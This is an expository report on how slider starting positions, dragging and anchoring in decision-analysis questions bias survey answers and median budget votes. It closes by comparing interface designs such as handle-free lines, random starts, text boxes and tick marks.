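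Many sliders also let people click on the line to make the handle jump there. In one experiment, Brucks and Levav recorded which method each person used, and only those who dragged gave answers closer to the handle's starting position. But participants chose their own method, and people who had already made up their minds may have been more likely to click. The next experiment therefore required some participants to drag and others to click. Those who had to drag still gave answers closer to the starting position.

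People who dragged a slider first pressed the mouse button sooner than those who clicked a radio button, but according to Blumberg, they took about as long to settle on an answer. This suggests that they started moving the handle while still thinking. In the last experiment, which tracked participants' eyes, people who dragged spent relatively more time looking at the options near the start than people who used buttons.

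### Attention or effort

When Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected for the pull in their own survey, they assumed that people stop short to save effort. This simpler explanation predicts many of the same results. A person who saves effort will stop too far to the right when the handle starts on the right, whether or not the options have a natural order.

Even the experiment that assigned people to drag or click cannot separate the two explanations, because clicking both removes the need to pass the other options and makes a distant option almost as easy to reach as a near one. The experiment is strong evidence that the movement matters, but weaker evidence that it matters because of attention.

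The timing fits the attention explanation better. Someone who has already decided and only wants to save effort has no particular reason to press the mouse button early. The eye movements are harder to interpret. People tend to watch a handle as they move it, so they would look at the early options even if they stopped to save effort. Brucks and Levav also point out that attention and choice affect each other, since people look longer at things they are about to choose. Slider users chose early options more often, so their choices may have caused some of their extra looking.

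Some participants quickly swiped the handle to one end of the scale, a behavior the researchers had not expected and named "whipping". Brucks told Blumberg that these participants knew at once that they wanted the most extreme answer. Whipping the handle to the far end moves it as far as it will go, so effort evidently does not deter everyone. But a swipe to the end is also the easiest long movement, because the handle stops there by itself and the person doesn't have to aim.

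Whipping suggests that people with extreme, settled opinions may not be biased by the handle's starting position, but the median of a vote depends on the people in the middle. Suppose the handle in the parks vote started at the left end of the line. The quarter of voters who want the least and the quarter who want the most answer accurately, but everyone in between stops 5 points short of their true preference. The mean falls by 2.5 points, from 120 to 117.5, but the median falls by 5 points, from 120 to 115.

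### Marking a given percentage

If effort causes the pull toward the default, people should stop short even when they know exactly where the handle belongs. The attention explanation doesn't predict this, because a person told to mark 67% does not consider 40% as a possible answer while moving the handle there.

In *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, Angelike and Reips (2026) asked 222 people to mark 13 percentages, from 5% to 95%, on a line whose ends stood for 0% and 100%. Each person marked every percentage twice. One group used a visual analogue scale, which has no handle until the person clicks. Three groups used sliders with thin handles that started at the left, in the centre or at the right. A fifth group used the browser's ordinary slider, which has a thicker handle that starts in the centre.

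The researchers switched off clicking on all the sliders, so people could only drag. This experiment therefore compared dragging with clicking, as Brucks and Levav's experiments did. For each answer, the researchers calculated the absolute error, the distance between the mark and the correct position.

| Scale | People | Average absolute error, in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 45 | 2.72 | 0.89 |
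| Slider starting in the centre | 38 | 3.35 | 1.80 |
| Slider starting at the right | 42 | 3.54 | 2.27 |
| Slider starting at the left | 48 | 3.80 | 1.72 |
| Browser's ordinary slider | 49 | 3.88 | 1.99 |

The average for all the sliders was 3.66, so the visual analogue scale was more accurate by 0.94 points. A difference this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments if the formats were equally accurate. The errors of people who clicked also varied less from one answer to the next. Participants did not notice the advantage. They rated their own accuracy at 5.04 out of 7 with the visual analogue scale and 4.94 with sliders.

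On the 300-pixel line that everyone used, 0.94 points is just under 3 pixels. On a budget slider from $0 to $1,200 billion, it would be about $11 billion. If about as many voters miss to the left as to the right, these errors nearly cancel in the median of a large vote. Voters in the federal budget experiment also saw the handle's position as a percentage, so they could correct a misplaced mark. The extra accuracy is useful for measuring one patient's pain, but it isn't enough to decide whether a vote should use a click-to-place scale.

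### What absolute error leaves out

Angelike and Reips found no significant difference in error between sliders that started at the left, in the centre and at the right. However, this comparison was very unlikely to detect an effect, so it does not show that the starting position has no influence when people know the answer.

The two groups should have had similar absolute errors, however strongly the starting position pulled their marks. If the left start made everyone's marks 2 points too low and the right start made them 2 points too high, the groups' marks would differ by 4 points. But their absolute errors would be about the same, because marks at 48 and 52 are equally far off when the correct answer is 50. The 13 percentages were also symmetrical around 50%, so the handle had to travel the same distance on average from either side.

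The comparison with the centre start is slightly more useful. The correct position was on average about 26 points from the centre, instead of 50, so a pull towards the start that was proportional to distance would have been about half as large. Among the three sliders with thin handles, the one that started in the centre had the smallest error. But the browser's ordinary slider also started in the centre, and it had the largest error.

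A small pull barely changes the absolute error, because people miss in both directions. If a group's marks scatter around the correct position in a bell curve, with an average absolute error of 3.66 points, shifting all of them by 1 point raises the average only to about 3.75. With 38 to 49 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.2 points between two starting positions, which is more than the whole difference between sliders and the visual analogue scale.

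Angelike and Reips plotted the direction of the errors for each percentage, but they did not test whether the marks were lower with a left start than with a right start. At 40% and 60%, the browser's ordinary slider, whose handle started in the centre, produced larger errors than any of the other scales. People put 40% too far to the left and 60% too far to the right, which is the opposite of a pull towards the default. The researchers thought the thick handle might be responsible.

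People's errors can still lean in one direction when the line has no handle. Participants tended to place values between 10% and 50% too far to the left, especially 25% and 33%. Reips and Funke had found the same in the original version of the experiment, which used only visual analogue scales. Someone who wants to spend a third of a budget on schools might therefore mark slightly less than a third, even on a line with no default.

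### A marker that always started at the left

*Accuracy and precision of responses to visual analog scales* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2022) provides a better test of whether people stop short, although the study was not designed for that purpose. In the laboratory experiment, 33 people marked ten values between 7 and 93 on a line from 0 to 100, ten times each. The researchers called the line a visual analogue scale, but a red marker started at its left end every time. The marker followed the mouse, and a click fixed it in place.

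The marks were on average 0.28 points too far left (95% confidence interval 0.70 points too far left to 0.13 points too far right), and the values were on average about 50 points from the start. So if everyone stopped short by the same fraction of the distance, that fraction was probably no more than about 1.4%.

People placed 16, 28 and 37 too far to the left but 69 and 72 too far to the right, which also does not look like a pull towards the marker's starting position. If the effort of moving the marker had held people back, they should have stopped short at 69 and 72 as well, since they had to move it much further.

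This test was easy for the participants, though. They could move the marker without holding down the mouse button, which took less effort than a real drag. They were also in a laboratory, where their only job was to be accurate. Paid workers filling in a long web survey might well stop moving the marker sooner.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that adding labelled ticks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 reduced the average absolute error from 3.02 to 0.82 points. This was a much larger difference than Angelike and Reips found when they changed from dragging to clicking.

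### Certain and uncertain answers

Dragging a slider pulled people's answers towards its starting position when they had to form an opinion. When they had a number to mark, the one experiment that used a fixed starting position and measured the direction of errors found little or no pull. This fits the idea that the pull mainly affects people who are still making up their minds, and it makes the effort of dragging less likely to explain the whole effect. People voting on a federal budget would then be more vulnerable than customers rating their own insurer, because few voters have an exact figure for transportation in mind.

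The evidence for this is still indirect, because the experiments differed in more than how certain people were of their answers. Brucks and Levav used eight separate options, Angelike and Reips used a continuous line, and the two pairs measured different things. Neither pair asked the same people both to mark given percentages and to state preferences on the same slider. An experiment could do this, starting the handle at the left for a random half of participants and at the right for the rest. If effort causes the pull, both kinds of answer should lean towards the start. If attention causes it, only the preferences should, most of all among people who say they are unsure. Angelike and Reips have published their data, so anyone could already do the part with given percentages by comparing the direction of the errors in their left-start and right-start groups.

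The attention explanation also implies that a default biases the median more when the handle starts at one end than when it starts near the median. In Brucks and Levav's main experiments, the handle started at one end, so everyone dragged it in the same direction and the whole set of answers shifted. In the federal budget vote, the handles started in the middle. Voters who wanted more spending dragged right and those who wanted less dragged left, each passing only the amounts between the default and their ideal. If the median was close to current spending, a voter near it would pass very few amounts and might hardly be affected. That would fit the close match between the two voting methods on three of the four budget items, but the experiments did not test a start in the middle. People may consider each option they pass when there are eight numbered ones, but it is unclear whether they do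 so on a line with hundreds of positions.

There is also little evidence about phones. Brucks and Levav admitted only people on laptops and desktop computers. Angelike and Reips had just 23 smartphone users, whose average error was 4.77 points, compared with 3.32 for everyone else. They cite a study by Park and Xiong in which sliders were more accurate than visual analogue scales on smartphones, but its 28 participants were all students using the same phone, and Funke's much larger web experiment had favoured visual analogue scales. *Slider versus Likert scales*, an article on questionnaires that people fill in during their daily lives, cites recent evidence that answers on touchscreen sliders are precise and consistent. But an answer can be precise even if dragging has influenced it. A thumb that covers the handle also hides the options it passes, which might weaken the effect of attention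 or simply make it harder to stop in the right place.

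## Starting points set by an analyst in decision analysis

A decision analyst asks one person a series of questions to build a numerical model of what that person values. This method is slower and more careful than recording a single answer from a slider, but arbitrary starting numbers may still affect it, because the analyst often begins by proposing a number.

### Scores, weights and a total

Keeney and Raiffa set out one of the most widely used methods, multiattribute value theory, in 1976. An attribute is a feature on which the options differ, such as the rent of an apartment or its distance from work. Each option gets a score on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Each attribute gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The option's overall value is then

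weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

If rent has a weight of 0.6 and commuting distance 0.4, an apartment that scores 0.5 on rent and 0.8 on distance has a value of 0.62. Adding weighted scores makes sense only if the benefit of a lower rent doesn't depend on how long the commute is.

The scores need some care because people may not value every euro equally. Midvalue splitting is a common way to find them. Suppose rents run from €700 to €1,500. The analyst proposes €1,100 as the dividing point and asks whether the renter would accept a larger increase in commuting distance for a drop from €1,500 to €1,100 or for a drop from €1,100 to €700. A renter who can barely afford €1,500 may choose the first drop, so the analyst tries a higher dividing point. If the two drops seem equally valuable at €1,200, that is the midvalue and scores 0.5. The analyst splits the two halves in the same way,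 which might give a score of 0.25 to €1,340 and 0.75 to €980.

As a check, the analyst asks whether going from €1,340 to €1,200 is worth as much as going from €1,200 to €980. This can catch careless answers, but it may miss a bias caused by the starting point. The renter located the other two points relative to the midvalue, so if the first proposal pulled the midvalue to one side, all three may still be consistent with each other.

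### How far the first proposal moved the scores

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested for this bias with an online questionnaire about renting an apartment. They recruited 440 people from six European countries and kept 320. They dropped 36 who had not finished and 84 who had given impossible answers, such as a midvalue outside the range. Those 84 were about a fifth of the people who finished, so the questions were evidently hard to understand.

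The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups compared rent drops at two proposed dividing points, and the fifth saw no proposals. Everyone then typed their own midvalue for rent, and did the same for a commute of between 5 and 20 km. The proposals were fixed, whereas a real analyst would have chosen the second based on the first answer and kept going until the person was indifferent.

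To see whether the starting points could change a decision, the researchers first made the two attributes equally important. They asked each participant to compare a cheap, distant apartment with an expensive, close one. If the participant preferred one, the researchers shortened the range of the more important attribute until the two apartments seemed equally good. The participant then completed the description of a third apartment to make it as good as the other two. The first two apartments always have a value of 0.5 in the model, because each is best on one attribute and worst on the other. The third should therefore also have a value of 0.5.

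In the table, a midvalue of 0 would be the lowest rent or shortest commute in the range, and 1 the highest or longest.

| Proposed rents | Rent midvalue | Commute midvalue | Value of third apartment | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: €860, €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 51% |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 62% |
| Low, then high: €860, €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 62% |
| High, then low: €1,340, €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 69% |
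| High: €1,340, €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 82% |

Over the full range of rents, the average midvalue was about €1,036 after low proposals and €1,092 after high ones. This €56 gap is about an eighth of the difference between the two groups' first proposals and about a third of the difference between their last ones. For commuting, the gap was about three quarters of a kilometre. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

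Shifts of this size can reverse a close decision. For example, if we draw straight lines between the average midvalues and the ends of the ranges, an apartment that costs €1,060 and is 11.5 km from work has a value of 0.47 after low proposals and 0.53 after high ones. Whether it ranks above an apartment with a value of 0.50 therefore depends on whether the proposals were low or high.

The last column shows how often this could happen. Everyone had said the three apartments were equally good, yet the models ranked the third one highest for 82% of people who saw high proposals and 51% of those who saw low ones. These rankings were calculated, though, and nobody in the experiment used them to choose an apartment. A renter might well object to a ranking that contradicted what they had just said.

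Sun and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner on production schedules, which gives some evidence from decisions that people did make. One method started everyone from a fixed schedule and offered improvements, and the starting schedule significantly affected the one people ended up with. When people could explore the possible schedules freely, the researchers found no significant effect.

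### Opposite proposals, or none

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei tested two remedies. One was to leave out the starting point. The other was counter-anchoring, which means proposing two numbers, one on each side of the likely answer, so that their biasing effects offset each other.

For rent, both remedies produced midvalues between those of the low and high groups. Counter-anchoring gave 0.45 or 0.46, depending on the order, almost exactly the average of the low and high groups' results. Both proposals seem to have influenced the answers, because the group whose last proposal was €860 ended up slightly above the group whose last proposal was €1,340. It should have ended up well below if only the last proposal mattered.

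Without a proposed starting point, the rent midvalue was 0.43, close to the low group's 0.42. If we use this as the baseline, high proposals raised the midvalue by 0.06 and low proposals lowered it by only 0.01. Counter-anchoring corrected only about half of the high proposals' effect, and its result was further from the baseline than that of the low proposals, which it was supposed to improve on. With about 60 people per group, however, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance, and the study found no significant difference between the remedies.

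The results for commuting were less clear. Counter-anchoring gave 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the low group's 0.40, and a test of all five groups narrowly missed significance. The remedies avoided the high group's result, but nothing here shows that two opposite proposals are better than none, and leaving them out saves two questions.

It is hard to say which group was most accurate, because nobody knows the participants' true midvalues. The best available benchmark is their statement that the third apartment was as good as the others. By that standard, the low group was the most accurate on average, with a value of 0.52, followed by the groups given remedies, with 0.54 to 0.56. But all five groups were significantly above 0.50, including the one without proposals, so something other than the proposals must have raised the values. Perhaps people made the third apartment slightly too attractive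 when they described it, and the low proposals happened to offset that error.

### Weights from tradeoffs

Starting points can also affect the weights. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei examined a method in which the analyst does not propose a number. They used 336 people's usable answers to a separate part of the same questionnaire. The apartments now differed in rent (€600 to €1,500), commute (5 to 15 km) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 m).

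In the tradeoff procedure, people state how much of one attribute would make up for a change in another. Participant 64 cared most about rent, then the commute, then the shops. The participant compared two apartments, both 500 m from the shops. The first cost €1,500 and was 5 km from work. The second was 15 km from work, and the participant had to state the rent that would make it as good as the first. They said €1,000, which had a score of about 0.42 on their rent scale, so the commute's weight was 0.42 times the weight of rent. Their answer to a similar question about the shops gave the shops a quarter of rent's weight.

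The analyst could also have compared the commute with the shops. The participant said that shortening the commute from 15 to 10 km was worth as much as having the shops 100 m away instead of 500 m. Since 10 km scored 0.5, the commute had twice the weight of the shops. The shops had 0.25 times rent's weight, so the commute now had 0.5 times rent's weight instead of 0.42 times.

In each question, the person improves one attribute from its worst level. If they start there and stop too soon, a small improvement in that attribute will seem to make up for a large one in the other, so the attribute they adjust gets too much weight. The commute therefore looks less important than it is when people adjust the rent, and more important than it is when they adjust the commute to match the shops.

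The average weights fit this prediction. People ranked the attributes differently, though 85% put rent first, so the table uses each person's own ranking.

| Attribute that the others are compared with | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both, combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The middle attribute had about a fifth more weight when the analyst used the least important attribute for the comparisons. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

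The last row shows the remedy, the best–worst tradeoff method, which uses the answers to both sets of questions and chooses the weights that minimize the largest disagreement with them. Sun and colleagues concluded that it reduced the bias because its weights for the most important and middle attributes were between the other two results. But with three attributes, the formula guarantees that the ratio of those two weights is a compromise. For participant 64, the ratio of rent to commute was 2.4 by one route, 2.0 by the other and 2.25 when combined. The formula also always gives the least important attribute the same weight as in the second row, so the study could not test the remedy for that attribute. A compromise is sensible when nobody knows which answer is wrong, but being in the middle does not prove that it is more accurate.

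The researchers also used each person's weights to rank 100 sets of five simulated apartments. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.69 between the rankings from the two single comparisons. Five apartments form ten pairs, so about one and a half pairs changed order on average. Rankings from the combined weights agreed more closely with those from each single comparison. Tau averaged 0.81 for one and 0.87 for the other, which means that about one pair and two thirds of a pair changed order, respectively. Random inconsistency in people's answers would also lower these figures, so they show how much the choice of questions can matter, but not how much of the disagreement comes from anchoring.

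Something other than anchoring may be the main cause of the shift in the weights. In a dissertation, *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), Sun describes scale compatibility, people's tendency to give more weight to the attribute they answer in. Someone who answers in euros may think more about rent, and someone who answers in kilometres may think more about the commute. Scale compatibility predicts the same pattern as stopping too soon, and the experiment could not separate the two because it always started from the worst level.

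An experiment in the dissertation, with 283 people choosing a water filter, varied the direction of adjustment. The most important attribute received more weight when people improved it from its worst level than when they gave some of it up from its best. Stopping too soon should raise the attribute's weight in both cases, so it does not readily explain the difference. Sun attributes the difference to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

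Other weighting methods do give people an explicit starting number. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had students weigh the attributes of different means of transport. SMART gives the least important attribute 10 points and works upward, while Swing gives the most important one 100 points and works downward. There was reason to think both methods make weights too even, and the same concern applies to the importance sliders in the federal budget vote. A method with two opposite starting points produced more uneven weights than either, which Rezaei and colleagues counted as an improvement. In the apartment studies, by contrast, a remedy counted as successful if its results fell between the extremes. When the true weights are unknown, whether a remedy appears to work depends on what one assumes about the original bias.

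### From the analyst's questions to a slider

In the rent experiment, as in Bernecker's survey, a starting number shifted preferences even though there was no slider. Participants filled in a blank in the final question, which Sun reproduces in the dissertation, so nobody could submit the proposed rent by skipping it. Replacing a slider with a text box might therefore leave some of the bias if the page still shows a suggested number.

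The size of the effect is harder to generalize to default slider positions, because the questionnaire, like the wheel of fortune experiment, made people consider each starting number before they answered. People may also treat an analyst's proposal as expert advice, especially when the question is as unfamiliar as this one.

Repeated questions could help or harm. Suppose a renter would accept any midvalue between €1,050 and €1,150. An analyst who starts at €860 and goes up in steps of €20 will stop at €1,060, and one who starts at €1,340 and goes down by the same steps will stop at €1,140. People who drag a slider may also stop at the first acceptable value they reach. But an analyst who approaches from both sides finds the range and can ask the renter about it, whereas a single slider answer does not show it.

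In one person's model, every biased score or weight affects the total and no one else's answers can offset it, whereas in a group vote a bias matters only if it moves the median. Sun suggests giving people different starting points and then combining their answers, but opposite biases cancel out only if they are equally strong. In the rent results, high proposals raised the average midvalue by 0.06 compared with the group that saw no proposals, while low ones lowered it by 0.01. If half of a group saw each kind, the average would still be 0.025 too high, or €20 on the full range.

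## Interface designs that reduce the pull

A default can bias a vote because some people leave the slider untouched and others drag the handle but stop too soon. Excluding untouched sliders from the count may not fix short drags, and may even make them worse.

The table compares seven designs for the parks vote. Voters' ideal values are again spread evenly from 60 to 180, so the true median is 120, and the line runs from 0 to 200. In the middle column, a representative fifth of voters do as little as the page allows. In the right-hand column, everyone answers, but people who drag a handle stop short of their ideal value by 5% of the distance from where the handle started.

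| Design | Median if a fifth do the minimum | Median if drags stop 5% short |
|---|---|---|
| Handle starts at 100 | 105 | 119 |
| Handle starts at 100 and voters must move it | 105 | 119 |
| Greyed-out handle at 100, no answer until touched | 120 | 119 |
| Handle parked off the left end | 120 | 114 |
| Handle starts at a random point | 117.4 | 119 |
| No handle until the first click | 120 | 120 |
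| Text box | 120 | 120 |

The organiser can also log which sliders voters touched and discard the untouched ones afterwards, which would raise the 105 in the top row to 120. The table has no row for this method because it doesn't change the ballot.

The two designs without a handle do best in the table. The table is based on the assumptions that people who leave a question blank want the same range of budgets as everyone else and that the format has no other influence on the answers, but either assumption could be wrong.

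### Lines without a starting answer

*Visual Decoding Operators* (2026), a study of how people read charts, used a slider with no starting position as a precaution against anchoring. Participants clicked anywhere on the slider's line, and a red dot appeared at the matching point on a curve. They could then move the dot by dragging the slider or pressing the arrow keys. A voter using such a slider could still stop dragging too soon, but the drag would be short. Someone who clicks 10 points from their ideal value and then drags 95% of the way there is off by half a point.

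If software can't hide the slider's handle, it can at least let people click on the line. Angelike and Reips disabled clicking for their experiment but strongly advise other researchers to allow it.

An off-scale start also separates skipped questions from answers. Buskirk and colleagues thought it seemed best on computers but perhaps not on phones, which have less room to park a handle beside the line. Another drawback in a vote is that everyone has to drag the handle a long way. The median voter in the parks example is 20 points from a default of 100 but 120 points from the left end of the line, so the same 5% shortfall lowers the median by 6 points instead of 1. Brucks and Levav's sliders started at an invalid zero, which is much like an off-scale start, and respondents' answers still leaned towards it.

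An organiser could start the handle on the left for half the voters and on the right for the rest. With the 5% shortfall, the two groups' medians would be 114 and 124, and the combined median would be 119.

Greying out the handle takes less programming. *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms* describes sliders whose handle and number box started grey, with the handle in the neutral position. The grey suggests to respondents that they haven't answered yet, but the handle still marks a point on the line, and people still drag from it. The study used this design to prevent bias but did not test it against an ordinary handle, so it is unclear how much the colour helps.

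### When a blank means "no change"

If the page shows current spending but the slider line has no handle, a voter who is content with current spending may think that leaving the line alone will keep it. Suppose current spending is 100 and there are 120 voters, one for each point between 60 and 180. If the 20 whose ideal values are within 10 points of current spending skip the question, 30 voters remain below 90 and 70 above 110, and the median rises from 120 to 130.

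Half of the remaining 100 votes must lie below the median. The 30 low votes supply part of that half, and the other 20 come from the voters between 110 and 130. The median is therefore 130, although it would have been 120 if everyone had answered. In general, if a share s of the electorate skips the question and all of them wanted less than the true median, the reported median is the ideal value with a share

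1/2 + s/2

of all ideal values below it. Here s is one sixth, which gives 58.3%, or 130.

The result moves away from current spending, as it does when the organiser discards untouched sliders. This could easily matter in a budget vote, because budget sliders tend to be long, and Liu and Conrad found more missing answers on their longest scales when the slider had no handle.

If those 20 voters pressed a button labelled "keep current spending", their votes would count as 100 and the median would return to 120. A separate "no opinion" button would let other people abstain openly.

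The first button could also act as a default, because pressing it is easier than choosing an amount. If a tenth of the voters pressed it for convenience, regardless of what they wanted, the median would be 113.3, the same as if they had left a slider at 100. But with the button, nobody is counted as supporting current spending without actively choosing it.

### Requiring people to move the handle

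Requiring voters to move the slider handle does not improve the median in the table. The fifth of voters who would have left it at 100 instead nudge it to 99 or 101. Both values are below 105, so the median stays at 105.

Like the insurance survey, an experiment in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* may have lost answers from people who agreed with the slider's starting value. The slider measured support for a video and started at zero, and participants who wanted to report no support had to click the handle or move it away and back. Unlike the study's other measures, this question had a notable number of missing answers, and the researchers suspected that some participants did not realise they had to touch the slider. Average support among those who answered was only about 21 in one group and 26 in the other, so many participants probably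 did not support the video at all. If many of the missing answers would have been zeros, these averages are too high.

Kaiser and Lepinteur used a gentler rule. They asked respondents who tried to finish without moving any of the sliders whether that was intentional. A vote could show a similar message, such as "Do you want to keep spending at 100?" Voters who agreed could confirm it without having to move the slider, and those who had missed the question could go back. Hurried voters could still just press "yes".

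### Starting at random

If the program draws each voter's starting position evenly from 0 to 200, untouched sliders no longer pile up at one value. Among them, the share below any point m is m/200. Among the accurate answers, the share below m is (m − 60)/120, as long as m lies between 60 and 180. With a fifth of the sliders untouched, the median is the point at which

0.2 × m/200 + 0.8 × (m − 60)/120 = 1/2.

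Starting each slider at a random position gives a median of 117.4, compared with 105 for a fixed default of 100. The fixed default makes every untouched slider count as a vote below the median. With random starts, about 41% of untouched sliders count as votes above it, so most of the bias cancels out.

The remaining bias of 2.6 points comes from the length of the line. The line's midpoint is 100, so the random votes average less than the true median of 120. A line from 0 to 240 would remove the bias, but the organiser would need to know the true median to choose it, and the vote is meant to find that median.

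Random starts don't reduce the bias from short drags in this example. Some voters drag up from 30 and others down from 170, but the starting positions average 100, and the median is 119, the same as with a fixed default of 100.

Random starting positions also add chance to the result. In a vote of 100 people with 20 untouched sliders, the random draw typically moves the median by about 3 points in either direction. With 2,000 voters and the same share of untouched sliders, the shift is about 0.6 points. A small club might reasonably object to setting its budget partly by chance.

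Random starting positions can also make an individual ballot misleading, because someone who skips the question may appear to want 13% of current spending, or 188%. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's task, sliders left at random positions would have had an average unevenness of about 0.3, compared with about 0.17 to 0.20 for participants, so a careless respondent would have looked like someone with unusual views.

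### Measuring the bias with random starts

The main advantage of random starts is that they let the organiser measure the default's influence. With a fifth of the sliders untouched, voters who start below 100 have a median of 105, and those who start above 100 have a median of 126.9. Apart from sampling error, the starting positions must have caused this 22-point gap.

Random starts also help show why people left the slider alone. People who skip the slider leave it untouched just as often when the handle starts at 10 or 190, where nobody's ideal value lies. Others leave it only when the handle starts close enough to their ideal value. If everyone accepts a start within 10 points of their ideal value, a sixth of the sliders that start between 70 and 170 stay where they are, but none that start below 50 or above 190 do.

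To detect short drags, the organiser can plot the answers of people who moved the handle against the handle's starting positions and fit a straight line. If everyone stops 5% short, the line rises by 5 points for every 100 points of starting position. With 2,000 voters in the parks example, chance would typically change the estimated rise by only about 1.3 points, so a 5% pull would stand out. The organiser could then correct each answer with the formula that Kaiser and Lepinteur used for partial pulls. This correction assumes that everyone stops short by the same fraction, so it should be reported alongside the original result.

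### Typing a number

A text box has no handle and no distance to drag, but it changes answers for another reason. In *Slider Scale or Text Box*, Thomas, Kyung and colleagues (2019) compared the two formats for payments and concluded that people who type a payment judge it relative to the start of the range, while slider users judge it relative to both ends. Slider answers therefore move towards the far end. People offer more with a slider than with a text box when bids go up from a low price, as on eBay, and less when bids go down from a high price, as on Priceline. In their 2018 working paper, Thomas and Kyung report 11 experiments and say that the strength of this effect depends on how the slider looks.

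Despite the apparent contradiction, this finding is compatible with Brucks and Levav's if seeing the far end of the range draws answers towards it and dragging holds them back. Their participants gave answers closer to the slider's start when using sliders than when using radio buttons, which also show both ends of the range. Replacing a slider with a text box would remove both influences, so the median could move in either direction.

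*Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* (Simas, 2024) found the same difference in an opinion survey. Respondents answered 15 questions on scales from 0 to 100, either all with sliders or all with text boxes. Slider answers were higher on nearly every question. Slider users also gave an average of 11.09 distinct values across the 15 questions, compared with 7.96 for people who typed, because typing encourages round numbers.

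Nine of the questions asked respondents to estimate what percentage of a political group supported a policy, so Simas could check the answers against a large election survey. Text-box answers were significantly less accurate on six of them. But low estimates tended to be wrong and high ones right, so a format that raises every answer would look more accurate on these questions and less accurate on questions where people guess too high.

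Rounding can move a median by at most half of the rounding step. If all the parks voters rounded to the nearest 25, for example, the median would move from 120 to 125. Typing can also be faster than using a slider. When Buskirk and colleagues asked people how many miles they had driven in the past year, those with a slider took about 12% longer than those with a text box.

### Who answers, and who gives up

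The format can also change who completes a survey. Funke and colleagues found that the odds of abandoning their web survey were 6.9 times as high with sliders as with radio buttons. If 1% of people gave up with buttons, about 6.5% would give up with sliders. The problems were worst among people with less than average education, and the researchers thought that differences in people's computers could not fully explain them.

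In a later web experiment, Funke compared sliders, visual analogue scales (where respondents click to place a marker) and radio buttons, with three, five or seven options. Sliders lowered the response rate, especially on mobile devices. They also took longer and changed the make-up of the sample and the distribution of answers. The visual analogue scales and buttons had no such side effects, even on touchscreens. Funke recommended avoiding sliders, and using buttons when there are only a few possible answers, unless the screen is too small for them.

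Toepoel and Funke (2018), in *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons*, reached a similar conclusion with scales of 5, 7 or 11 points on computers, tablets and phones. Sliders produced lower average answers and more missing ones than buttons did, and they also did worse than click-to-place scales. Buttons and click-to-place scales are both answered with a click, so dragging is the most likely cause.

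Other results weaken the case for clicking over dragging. Suzer-Gurtekin (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Analog Scales to Measure Expectations*, cites a 2006 web experiment by Couper and colleagues in which visual analogue scales led more people to skip questions or quit, though the distribution of answers did not change. In the insurance survey, 4% of people quit on computers, 11% on tablets and 17% on smartphones, but Buskirk and colleagues found no systematic difference between sliders and buttons. The large effect found by Funke, Reips and Thomas may therefore have depended partly on their software. The case for clicking is still stronger, because both direct comparisons with dragging favoured it.

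The effect of dropout on the median depends on which voters quit. If a tenth of the parks voters quit, the median stays at 120 if they are a cross-section of the group, but falls to 114 if they all wanted more than 120.

### Marks on the line

Answers can still cluster at particular points on a slider that starts without a handle. *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders* reports an experiment by Matejka, Glueck and colleagues with 2,000 users and 250,000 trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, people rated 50 shades of grey on a line from white to black. The handle appeared only when the mouse pointer came within 100 pixels of the line, and it followed the pointer until the person clicked. A default position therefore could not explain a cluster of answers in the middle of the line.

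The shades were evenly spaced, so the ratings should have formed a fairly smooth histogram. With five tick marks, the middle tick received more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would give it. The handle did not snap to the ticks, and thin, faint ticks attracted answers about as strongly as heavy ones. With 21 ticks, the middle spike fell to 2.2 times the expected number. A plain line without ticks still produced a slight bump in the middle.

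Shading the line in alternating light and dark bands gave people the same reference points as 11 ticks, but their answers were spread almost as smoothly as on a plain line. This surprised Matejka and colleagues, so they repeated the test with 80 more people and got the same result. Outlined white bands did no better than ticks, perhaps because the outlines drew attention to the boundaries.

Ticks help people who already know what number they want, as García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also found. In a second task, Matejka and colleagues asked people to mark given percentages. People were most accurate with a label showing the handle's current value, but it made them slow, and in the grey task it drew answers to round numbers such as 10% and 50%. The researchers recommend this label when precision matters, and shaded bands with labels only at the ends when low bias matters.

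In the parks vote, a tick at 100 that attracted only people within 10 points of it would not change the median. A tick at 125 with the same attraction would move the median from 120 to 125, because it would attract the middle voter. Marking current spending on the slider is therefore riskiest when the median is likely to be close to it. However, the error could not exceed the distance over which the tick attracts people, whereas untouched sliders can pull the median much further.

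### Running a median vote

The evidence favours a plain or banded line with amounts at both ends and no handle until the voter clicks. The page can state current spending in words beside the line, which informs voters without marking a point on it. After the click, a number box should show the exact amount and let the voter edit it. Each item also needs buttons for "keep current spending", "no opinion" and "clear my answer". If the software requires a visible handle, the organiser should start it at a random position and let people click on the line.

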